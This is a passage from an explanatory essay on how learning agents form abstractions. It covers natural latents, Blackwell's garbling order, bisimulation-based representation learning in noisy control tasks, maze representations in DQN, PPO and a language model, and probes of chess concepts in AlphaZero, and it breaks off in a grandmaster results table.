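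The guarantee also doesn't imply that Alice and Bob have the same concepts. If Bob stores a whole photograph, it contains Alice's fact about the vase, but Bob may have no separate variable for that fact and may never use it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that limited bandwidth would push learners further towards natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are related. This argument applies to learners that predict observations. A MuZero-style robot rewarded only for arrival doesn't have to predict either photograph, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

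### A message between the world and the action

In the essay *Natural Abstraction* (2023), the pseudonymous writer paulom uses a small game to study how limited capacity affects learners that care about reward. An encoder φ maps the state of the world x to a message, and a policy π chooses an action a based only on that message. The agent receives a utility U(x, a). There are fewer messages than states, so the encoder has to give some states the same message, and the groups of states that share a message form a state abstraction. paulom asks when agents with different utilities would choose the same encoder.

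Economists have long studied this game. David Blackwell proved that encoder φ is at least as good as φ′ under every utility function exactly when φ′ is a *garbling* of φ, meaning that one could produce the messages of φ′ from those of φ, perhaps with added noise. For encoders without randomness, this means that φ separates every pair of states that φ′ separates.

If φ′ is a garbling of φ, it can't be better, because an agent with φ can garble its own messages and then do whatever it would have done with φ′. For the converse, suppose φ′ isn't a garbling of φ. Then φ′ makes possible some pattern of states and actions that φ doesn't. The patterns that φ allows form a convex set, because an agent can mix two policies at random, so a flat surface can separate this set from the pattern that only φ′ allows. The direction of that surface gives a utility function for which φ′ is better.

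A signal that carries more information isn't always more useful. The suit of a playing card carries 2 bits and the answer to "is it an ace?" carries only 0.39, but an agent betting on aces would prefer the answer. Blackwell's ordering can't rank two different partitions with the same number of groups, so it gives no reason to expect bounded agents with the same capacity to choose the same partition.

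Any partition of states is best for some agent. Consider an agent with one numbered action for each group, which gets a utility of 1 for choosing the action that matches the current state's group and 0 otherwise. *Natural Abstraction* notes that no other partition with the same number of groups lets this agent get 1 in every state. One could define a utility for which the delivery robot's best two-way division puts "vase intact, screen lit" with "vase broken, screen dark". People have no word for that group, but an agent with that utility and only two messages would need it.

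Even a single agent may not keep its concepts as its capacity grows. Suppose an agent must name either the row or the column of a state in a grid with three rows and four columns, where all twelve states are equally likely. It scores 4 for the right row, 5 for the right column, and nothing for a wrong answer. With three messages, the best encoder reports the row and always scores 4, because using the messages for columns would miss a quarter of the states and average only 3.75. With four messages, the best encoder reports the column and always scores 5. Row and column are independent, so one extra message makes the agent replace its old abstraction with an unrelated one.

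So far, each utility function could reward any combination of state and action. Now the agents share a world in which actions lead to outcomes, and their utilities depend only on those outcomes. For example, a lock has one of four colours and one of five numbers. An agent can open it with a key of the right colour, which jams 1% of the time, or a code for the right number, which never fails. Opening the lock produces whichever outcome the agent wants. With four messages, every agent does best to report the colour, which lets it succeed 99% of the time. If it reported the number instead, it could recognise only four of the five and would succeed 80% of the time. With five messages, every agent does best to report the number. Agents of the same size therefore all use the same abstraction, but the larger agents' abstraction is unrelated to the smaller agents'.

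*Natural Abstraction* also constructs a world that suits the hypothesis better, in which all agents agree on the best partition into four groups. They disagree on the best partitions into 5 to 13 groups, but all the partitions they would choose subdivide the original four groups, and the extra groups add little utility. The essay describes this agreement as deliberately built in and leaves open which realistic environments would behave the same way.

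The essay mentions an idea from Wentworth that might avoid the dependence on size. A person can reason about the DNA that trees of a species share without holding the sequence in memory. If learners can refer to summaries too big for them to store, small and large learners might still rely on the same ones. The essay describes this idea as intuitively compelling but has no model of how it would work.

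### Pixels, cubits and justice

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar case against the hypothesis with a six-by-six grid of pixels. An agent moves a cursor around the grid and can flip any pixel between black and white. Agent A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the middle square. Both agents see the same grid and have too little memory to store a separate rule for each pixel. A would probably learn "top half" and "bottom half", and B "rim" and "middle". The essay concludes that learners converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. This conclusion is close to trivial, because learners that are similar in all these ways are nearly identical.

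A commenter who defends the hypothesis agrees that agents need similar environments to converge, but argues that sufficiently capable agents don't need to meet the other conditions. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The commenter argues that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrow agents use different parts of the set while general agents need nearly all of it. The commenter says it would count against the hypothesis if general agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge.

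The pixel game doesn't provide that test, because its pixels start out random and independent. No part of the grid carries information about any other, so there is no natural latent to find. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups, and nothing in the grid favours a split into halves over a split into rim and middle. Another commenter adds that these groups belong to the utility functions and not to the environment, then imagines both agents on the same board. To predict what B will do, A has to learn about the rim and the middle. A learner that lives among people would have the same reason to learn distinctions that only people care about.

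Differences between cultures raise the problem for human concepts too. Different societies have measured length in metres, yards, cubits and stadia. A defender can say that the unit is a convention but distance itself is natural, and that any society would find trees taller than grass. The natural latent conditions help explain why "tree" is an easy case. Either a leaf or a piece of bark can be enough to identify a tree's species, so the species is at least roughly redundant across the tree's parts.

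"Justice" is much harder. Two people can agree on every observable fact about a trial and still disagree about whether the verdict was just. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can't settle this, because it concerns only variables that explain observations. But we can observe what people *call* just, and it affects their votes, protests and verdicts. A learner that has to predict those things may well need a concept of what a particular society calls just. That concept would vary between societies, as units of length do, and having it would not give the learner a reason to act justly.

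A more modest proposal, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved from very different ancestors under similar pressures. Learners would likewise arrive at the same abstractions under similar pressures in similar environments. This fits the message game, where agreement depends on the world, the utilities and the number of messages. The hypothesis also implies that changing a network's architecture or training could remove a concept it previously shared with people.

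## Noisy control tasks and a maze: which differences trained networks ignore

If similar pressures lead learners to similar abstractions, changing how a network learns should change what it ignores. Researchers can check this in tasks where they know which differences matter. For example, a simulated robot may have to run while a traffic video plays in the background, where the video affects neither the robot's reward nor its movements.

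### Training an encoder to match a metric

The exact bisimulation metric ignores a background video, just as it ignores the delivery robot's flickering screen. Luo and colleagues prove this by following the metric's calculation round by round, starting with all distances at zero. Two images that show the robot in the same pose against different backgrounds give the same reward for each action and the same probability of reaching each next pose, so we can pair the possible next images by pose. The images in each pair differ only in background, so their distance was zero after the previous round, and the distance between the original two images therefore stays at zero.

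Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training method called deep bisimulation for control, or DBC. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers z, and DBC trains it so that the distance between two lists matches the metric. It picks two recorded moments, i and j, and reduces

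( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²,

where ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the differences between the two lists, r is the reward, and P̂ is a learned model's prediction of the next encoding. The model predicts a bell curve for each number, with mean μ and spread σ, because the Wasserstein distance W₂ between such predictions has a simple formula, √(‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖²).

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.8, the predicted means differ by 0.3, the spreads differ by 0.4, and γ is 0.9. Then W₂ is 0.5 and the target distance is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If the two encodings are 1 apart, training pulls them closer.

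The exact metric takes a maximum over all actions, which is impractical for a robot whose actions are continuous, so DBC compares only the actions the agent took. Luo and colleagues show that the resulting metric, which depends on the policy, is guaranteed to ignore noise only if the policy already ignores it.

The delivery robot shows how this can fail. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is exactly 1/11. Going fast past an intact vase and going slowly are then both worth 10/11, so one optimal policy is to go fast when the wall screen is lit and slowly when it is dark. Under this policy, the expected immediate reward is 10/11 in the lit state and ½ in the dark state. The policy-dependent metric therefore places the two states at least 0.41 apart, although the screen affects nothing.

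Zhang, McAllister and colleagues nevertheless found DBC substantially more robust to distracting backgrounds than methods that train an encoder to reconstruct the image. Reconstruction rewards a network for storing everything in the image, whether or not the task requires it. *StarWM* (2026) measured the effect in DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its world by reconstructing images. In the simplest test, the task depended on an object's shape but not its position. DreamerV3 encoded the position with high precision, but after it had predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing new images, a probe could read the shape with only 67.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the irrelevant content became more complex.

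### Five methods and 370 noisy settings

Luo and colleagues tested whether the metric itself accounts for the benefits of methods like DBC. They compared DBC with four later methods (DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) that measure distances in different ways. All five add a metric loss to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control.

There were also two baselines without a metric loss. One was SAC alone. The other was DeepMDP, which trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next output. The latter is called *self-prediction*. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the simplest form of the loss as

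‖f(φ(x, a)) − φ(x′, a′)‖²,

where φ is the encoder, x and a are the current observation and action, x′ and a′ are the next ones, and f is a small network that makes the prediction. Luo and colleagues use a version in which f predicts a probability distribution.

Their tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, swing, walk or run. In 20 tasks the agent receives a list of numbers describing the body, and in 14 it receives images. The researchers added random numbers to the lists and put photographs, driving videos or random pixels behind the bodies. In some settings they mixed the random numbers with the useful ones, or tested agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training. This gave 370 combinations of task and noise.

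A high score doesn't show that the encoder ignores the noise, since later layers could filter it out. Luo and colleagues therefore also calculated a *denoising factor*,

DF = (N − P)/(N + P),

where P is the average distance between the encodings of two observations with the same task state but different noise, and N is the average distance for two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. If P is 1 and N is 3, DF is 0.5. A DF of 1 means that changing the noise leaves the encoding unchanged, so no probe could read the noise from it. A DF of 0 means that changing only the noise moves the encoding as far as switching to a random observation.

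SimSR had the best scores and denoising factors on most tasks with numerical observations, and RAP had the best scores on most image tasks. But Luo and colleagues used RAP's published settings, which they say almost disable its metric learning. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, while DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. Grey video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work, were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background. Random pixels were the hardest background.

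### What filtered out the noise

SimSR scales every encoding to the same length, so Luo and colleagues tried a similar step, *layer normalisation*, in all seven methods. It rescales the numbers in an encoding to a common average and spread. The table gives average scores across six noisy tasks with numerical observations, where the maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
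|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP's average score more than doubled, reaching SimSR's level without a metric loss. DBC, which is essentially DeepMDP with a metric loss added, scored less than half as much as DeepMDP when both had layer normalisation. SimSR also depended on self-prediction, and a simplified version did much worse without it.

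These scores reflect the whole agent, so Luo and colleagues also trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. An ordinary SAC agent collected the data, and the encoder did not affect its behaviour. The metric loss filtered out some noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the denoising factor, and adding reward prediction improved it only slightly.

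The experiments are evidence against distance matching as a way to achieve bisimulation, but not against bisimulation as an account of what a network needs to keep. DeepMDP pursues the same goal as DBC without measuring distances, because an encoding that is enough to predict both the reward and the next encoding for every action meets the conditions for bisimulation.

The noise in the six tasks also suited self-prediction, because it consisted of random numbers drawn afresh at every step. Storing such noise makes the next encoding harder to predict, which raises the loss. A video that plays in a fixed order is predictable, so self-prediction does much less to make an encoder drop it. Likewise, training a delivery robot this way would favor dropping the flickering screen but not the condition of the vase, which is easy to predict, even if the robot were rewarded only for arriving.

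*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps most when rewards carry little information. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) adds an extra layer so that the self-prediction loss constrains the encoding less directly, and trains the network to predict the next observation and short-term value as well.

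### Repairs to the metric

Several groups have tried to repair the metric. One problem arises when rewards are rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), who introduced DBC-normed in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved that no policy-dependent distance can exceed the largest difference in expected reward divided by 1 − γ. If an agent has never received a reward, all its estimated distances shrink towards zero, and the loss pushes the encoder to merge everything. In a delivery robot that has yet to complete a delivery, the loss would push the encoder to merge the two rooms.

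*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this collapse by replacing recorded rewards with random draws from a predicted bell curve whose spread σ has a set minimum. The draws for two states with the same predicted reward then differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. But independent draws for two copies of the *same* state would differ by as much, so the randomness keeps the distances above zero without showing which differences matter.

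The change still helped in practice. Liang and colleagues compared predicted and real rewards on three robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, and predicted rewards worked significantly better on most of the tasks. Their full system, which also rewards the agent for exploring, reached success rates of 87.9% and 98.4% on two of the harder tasks. Each experiment used three random seeds.

Another problem is that the policy-dependent metric compares average rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two states where the agent picks between two actions with equal probability. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, but the rewarded action differs between the states. The average reward is ½ in both, and the metric puts the states at distance zero even though the agent has to act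 differently in them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead average the difference in reward over all pairs of actions, which gives ½ for these two states. But the formula also gives ½ when either state is compared with itself, because the agent could choose different actions on two visits. Their training method avoids part of this problem by comparing state-action pairs. It also learns how much weight to give to differences in reward and to differences in what follows.

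They tested the changes on nine image-based control tasks. Without the changes, MICo and SimSR each scored lower on seven of the nine than DrQ-v2, the algorithm they were added to. With the changes, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. On a reaching task, SimSR's score rose from 95 to 857, compared with 572 for DrQ-v2. These were the standard versions of the tasks, so the results show better learning but don't show whether the changes improve noise filtering.

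The distance between encodings must also be able to reach the values it is meant to match. SimSR's distance cannot exceed 2, but Luo and colleagues point out that the true metric can be larger. *PAMD* (2026) argues that results depend on how well the metric fits the distance used for the encodings, and adapts that distance during training.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward from the metric so that one encoder can serve many tasks. Two states should have close encodings if the same sequences of actions make them evolve in similar ways. Without the reward, all distances could again shrink to zero, so something else in training has to keep the encodings apart. Dropping the reward also changes which differences count as irrelevant. A broken vase stays broken whatever the robot does, while an intact one may break, so training should favor separating their encodings even if the delivery robot's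 reward doesn't depend on the vase.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, abandon distances instead. Their method, VIBES, maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [ log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) ].

Here p predicts the next encoding from only the current encoding and an action, while q, a second network, predicts it from the full history of observations and actions. If q predicts better than p, the current encoding lacks information that would have helped. With an ideal q, the first two terms together average at most zero, and they reach zero only when the encoding contains all the information in the history about the next encoding and p uses it correctly. The last term favors encodings that predict the reward.

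Freed and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't remove distractions, because an encoder that stored the entire history would also satisfy it. To make the encoder discard information, they limit how much each encoding can carry by adding a small amount of random noise and fixing the length of the encoding's average. This is a practical version of the bounded agent in the Tiger problem, although the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the encoder drops the right information.

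VIBES had the highest average score on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of control tasks with strong visual distractions, and significantly outperformed earlier methods. On robot-arm tasks set in realistic rooms, it did about as well as a version of DreamerV3 with more than three times as many learned parameters. Freed and colleagues also found that VIBES's encodings reflected symmetries in how a body moves, such as rotations.

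### One maze, two ways of grouping it

The researchers decided in advance what counted as noise in the control tasks. A maze is a harder test because every position is relevant to the task, and theories of abstraction disagree about which positions to merge. Halvagal and colleagues used a computer version of a labyrinth that neuroscientists had built for mice. The maze branches like a tree, and the agent must make six two-way choices to reach the goal.

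Two networks with the same layers learned to solve the maze from overhead images. One was trained with DQN, which estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest. The other was trained with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. PPO also estimates values, but mainly to make its updates less erratic.

Halvagal and colleagues compared two ways of grouping positions. An MDP homomorphism merges positions that match once the actions are relabelled, such as corresponding points in two mirror-image branches that both lead away from the goal. Policy-irrelevance merges positions that have the same best action, however far they are from the goal. A person who knows a maze might describe a junction either way, as "two turns from the goal" or "go left here".

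To see which grouping each network had learned, the researchers recorded its activations at every position and measured the *cosine similarity* of each pair. This is 1 if two activation patterns point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers compared the average similarity within each kind of group with the average over all pairs, before and after training.

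After training, the DQN network had similar activations for positions that a homomorphism merges, but not for positions that merely shared a best action. The PPO network had the reverse pattern. Both patterns appeared before performance peaked.

The two groupings overlap little enough for the difference between the DQN and PPO networks to be informative. A homomorphism merges 2.4% of all pairs of positions, while 30% of pairs share a best action. Of the pairs that a homomorphism merges, 62% also share a best action, so some similarity by action is unavoidable in the DQN network. But a homomorphism merges only 5% of the pairs that share a best action, far too few to explain why the PPO network groups positions by action.

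DQN learns from stored experience, which may come from older policies, while PPO learns only from experience collected with its current policy. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA(n), which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four choices and retrained the other two networks on it. The SARSA(n) network grouped positions by homomorphism, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

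However, the DQN network may have learned to encode value rather than the homomorphism itself. Positions that a homomorphism merges have the same value, because they are equally far from the goal. Halvagal and colleagues say that a good encoding of value happens to match the homomorphism in this maze. Telling the two explanations apart would require a task with many positions that have equal values but that no homomorphism merges.

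### Cartpole, Pong and transfer between games

Cartpole and Pong provide a weaker test because neither has a known exact homomorphism. Halvagal and colleagues instead compared states with their mirror images, reversing left and right in Cartpole and top and bottom in Pong. Only the DQN networks had more similar activations for mirrored states than for random pairs, and in Pong the difference was slight.

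The grouping by action was less clear-cut. In Cartpole, both networks had similar activations for states with the same chosen action and opposed activations for states with different actions. In Pong, only the PPO network grouped states by action, and only in its last layers. So the simple contrast from the maze doesn't fully carry over to other tasks.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the groupings affect later learning. They expected knowledge of a symmetry to carry over between games better than knowledge of which button to press. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and trained them on another game for 20 million. The table gives average scores over three seeds. Breakout and Space Invaders share a left-right symmetry, while Pong has a top-bottom symmetry.

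| Second game | First game | Same symmetry | DQN: new → pretrained | PPO: new → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Space Invaders | Yes | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | No | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | Yes | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | No | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |
| Pong | Breakout | No | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
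| Pong | Space Invaders | No | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |

Pretraining raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and PPO's in only one. Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's failure when moving from Space Invaders to Pong to the change in symmetry. But DQN's score rose slightly when moving from Breakout to Pong, which involves the same change. Moving from Breakout to Space Invaders keeps the symmetry and brought almost no gain.

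Most of DQN's gains were also smaller than the variation between runs. In another test, with a single seed, 200 million steps of pretraining gave neutral or negative results, possibly because networks become less able to learn after long training. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how they group states, and Halvagal and colleagues call the link between grouping and transfer a correlation. A causal test would add a loss that makes a PPO network group states by homomorphism, then check whether the network transfers better.

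### The maze in a language model

Halvagal and colleagues also described a smaller maze, with 15 junctions, to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. They numbered the junctions at random and asked the model to find its way from a start to a goal, step by step. They recorded the model's activations after it read the starting position, and repeated the test with six ways of writing out the same maze.

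In every prompt format, junctions with the same best action had similar activations. Grouping by homomorphism was clear when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters, and weaker when it listed the connections in order from the root. When the same list was shuffled, junctions that a homomorphism merges were hardly more alike than junctions at the same depth in the tree. Depth is the baseline because merged junctions are always at the same depth, so a model that tracked only depth would seem to have captured part of the symmetry.

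These similarities show how the model arranged the junctions internally, but they don't show whether it used that arrangement to choose a route. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that further training with PPO or similar methods, which developers often use to improve language models, could push the models towards grouping situations by action, but they have not tested this.

In the maze, the DQN network followed the MDP homomorphism and the PPO network followed policy-irrelevance. Neither theory predicts which network will follow it, because each describes what an agent can merge but not which algorithm will merge it. The maze results would fit if a network groups states by whatever its loss trains it to output, which is values for DQN and actions for PPO. But that doesn't explain why DQN also grouped states by action in Cartpole, or why the language model's grouping changed with the prompt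 while its weights stayed the same. Halvagal and colleagues say they have no formal theory that predicts which symmetries will emerge from a given algorithm.

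## Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's predecessor to MuZero, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, so any concept its network shares with chess players was not copied from them. A language model, by contrast, may group the junctions of a maze as people do because it learned from what people wrote.

Chess players have named concepts for centuries, and programmers have turned many of them into formulas. *Material* is the number and strength of a player's remaining pieces, *mobility* is their freedom to move, and *king safety* is how well the king is protected from attack. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, calculates a score for each.

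### Reading concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used these scores as labels for probes. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 blocks and then, like MuZero's, to a policy head and a value head. Each block produces 16,384 activations. For every concept, every block and many stages of training, the researchers fitted a linear probe by minimising

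(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where zₙ contains the activations for position n, cₙ is the concept's value there, and w and b are the probe's fitted numbers. The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which leaves the probe less room to learn the concept by itself.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. McGrath and colleagues scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. They rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts in the same way, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. As controls, they trained some probes to predict concepts from the raw board and others to predict random numbers instead of concepts.

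| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces each side has | Easy to read from the raw board and from every block, even before training |
| Difference between the two sides' piece counts | Readable only after training, and better in later blocks |
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Can the player to move take the enemy queen? | High accuracy, rising over the early blocks |
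| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | High accuracy, rising through the whole network |
| Stockfish's overall score for threats | Relatively low accuracy, with a peak in the early blocks |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its best |

An r² of 0.75 means the probe's squared error is a quarter of the error from guessing the average. That is a good result for a total score that combines many features of the position. Early in training, probes could recover almost none of it. The network also computes some simpler facts that a sparse linear probe can't get from the raw board. The *bishop pair*, one bishop on dark squares and one on light, becomes clearest very late in training and in the middle to late blocks, according to a summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

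Many of the concepts that probes predict poorly involve pawns. The network may lack these concepts, but the penalty on the probe's weights may also lower accuracy, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can't use all the squares they might occupy. Low accuracy for threats is just as hard to interpret. A threat score depends on which threats exist and how much each one matters, and AlphaZero may weigh them differently from Stockfish.

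One set of errors did reveal a difference between AlphaZero's evaluation and Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula doesn't have to anticipate the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little.

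### The order in which concepts come to predict value

To see how human concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the value head's output from a list of concept scores,

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen, after 128,000 training steps.

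*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also uses broader concepts to predict value. In the 2021 version, material began to predict value at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. The 2022 journal version averages over three training runs and gives a slightly different order. Material and *space*, the amount of territory a player controls, had weights distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000, when probes also began to predict many concepts well.

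Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described a similar order before he saw these results. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. The next version, from 64,000 steps, stood out for how well it handled king safety.

This order resembles the way people learn chess, but AlphaZero's choice of openings changed in the opposite direction from that of human players. Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares, and they slowly took up other first moves. The variety of their first moves rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely, a variety of 4.32 bits, which fell to 2.86 bits as it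 trained.

The formula for value also shows only a correlation. Its inputs are concept scores calculated from the board, so a good fit doesn't show that the network calculates value from those concepts. The formula and the probe results are consistent for Stockfish's *imbalance* score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side. A linear probe can read this score in early blocks but not in the last one, and the score adds almost nothing to the prediction of value. The network may use this information for an intermediate step and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

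### Changing what the network represents

Like other probes, those of McGrath and colleagues can't show whether the network uses a concept. Testing this by changing the board is difficult because one change can alter several concepts. Suppose an enemy rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king. If a researcher moves the queen to safety, the king is left in check, so two concepts have changed at once. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but could push them so far from their normal values that the network's later calculations make no sense.

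Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried the second approach on AlphaZero. They found a direction in its activations for each of several strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece. They then shifted the activations slightly along each direction while the network processed puzzles on its theme. The policy head chose the right move more often, especially for directions that had best separated positions with the theme from those without it. This is evidence that some human concepts in AlphaZero affect its moves.

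A study of a simpler game provides more detailed evidence. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play without a separate model of the world like MuZero's. They suspected that it nevertheless planned ahead, using two concepts for each square of the eight-by-eight grid:

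- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does; and
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Both concepts describe the agent's own future behaviour, so Bush and colleagues could label a square only after watching the rest of the game. Their probes predicted each square's label from just 32 activations and did far better than probes given the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as expected if the agent was improving its plan during those steps.

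The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction that pointed along the long route to the activations at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

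| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random directions varied widely, but the probe's directions worked better in every case. The agent therefore uses these concepts, and a person might well sketch a plan with the same arrows. The concepts appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps.

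None of the theories of abstraction requires the agent to store these arrows. Policy-irrelevance, for example, requires it only to distinguish situations with different best next moves. The arrows describe pushes many moves away, but the agent seems to need them to work out its next move. The theories specify which situations an agent has to distinguish when it makes its final choice, but not which intermediate results it needs to make that choice with limited computation. Some concepts in AlphaZero's early blocks, such as threats, may also be intermediate results.

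### Concepts that players had not named

A probe needs a concept defined in advance, so Schut and colleagues used another method to look for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search favours one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a vector v that solves

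min ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the favoured line and of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁ again keeps most of the entries at zero. If a single activation is always higher along the favoured line, a vector with one non-zero entry is enough. (A vector of zeros also meets the conditions, so the solver has to exclude it.) For concepts that explain what a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that any solution the solver can't improve by a small change is the best one overall.

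Finding a vector proves little by itself, because in a layer with 16,384 activations some vector will nearly always fit the few lines from one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first stage tested *teachability*. For each candidate vector, the researchers collected other positions where it separated good lines from bad. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

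The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and counted the independent directions the activations spanned.

| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 730 | 728 |
| Last block before the two heads | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Value head, first layer | 64 | 64 |
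| Value head, second layer | 86 | 88 |
| Policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in the network's last shared block, although their raw boards span slightly fewer. A vector passed the filter if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This filter removed another 27.1% of the vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

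Schut and colleagues take the difference in span as a sign that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. But both columns contain AlphaZero's activations, so they compare the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, not the concepts that each uses to understand those positions. A grandmaster might understand a position from AlphaZero's games without ever having reached it in their own.

The test with people is therefore more informative. Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

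| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
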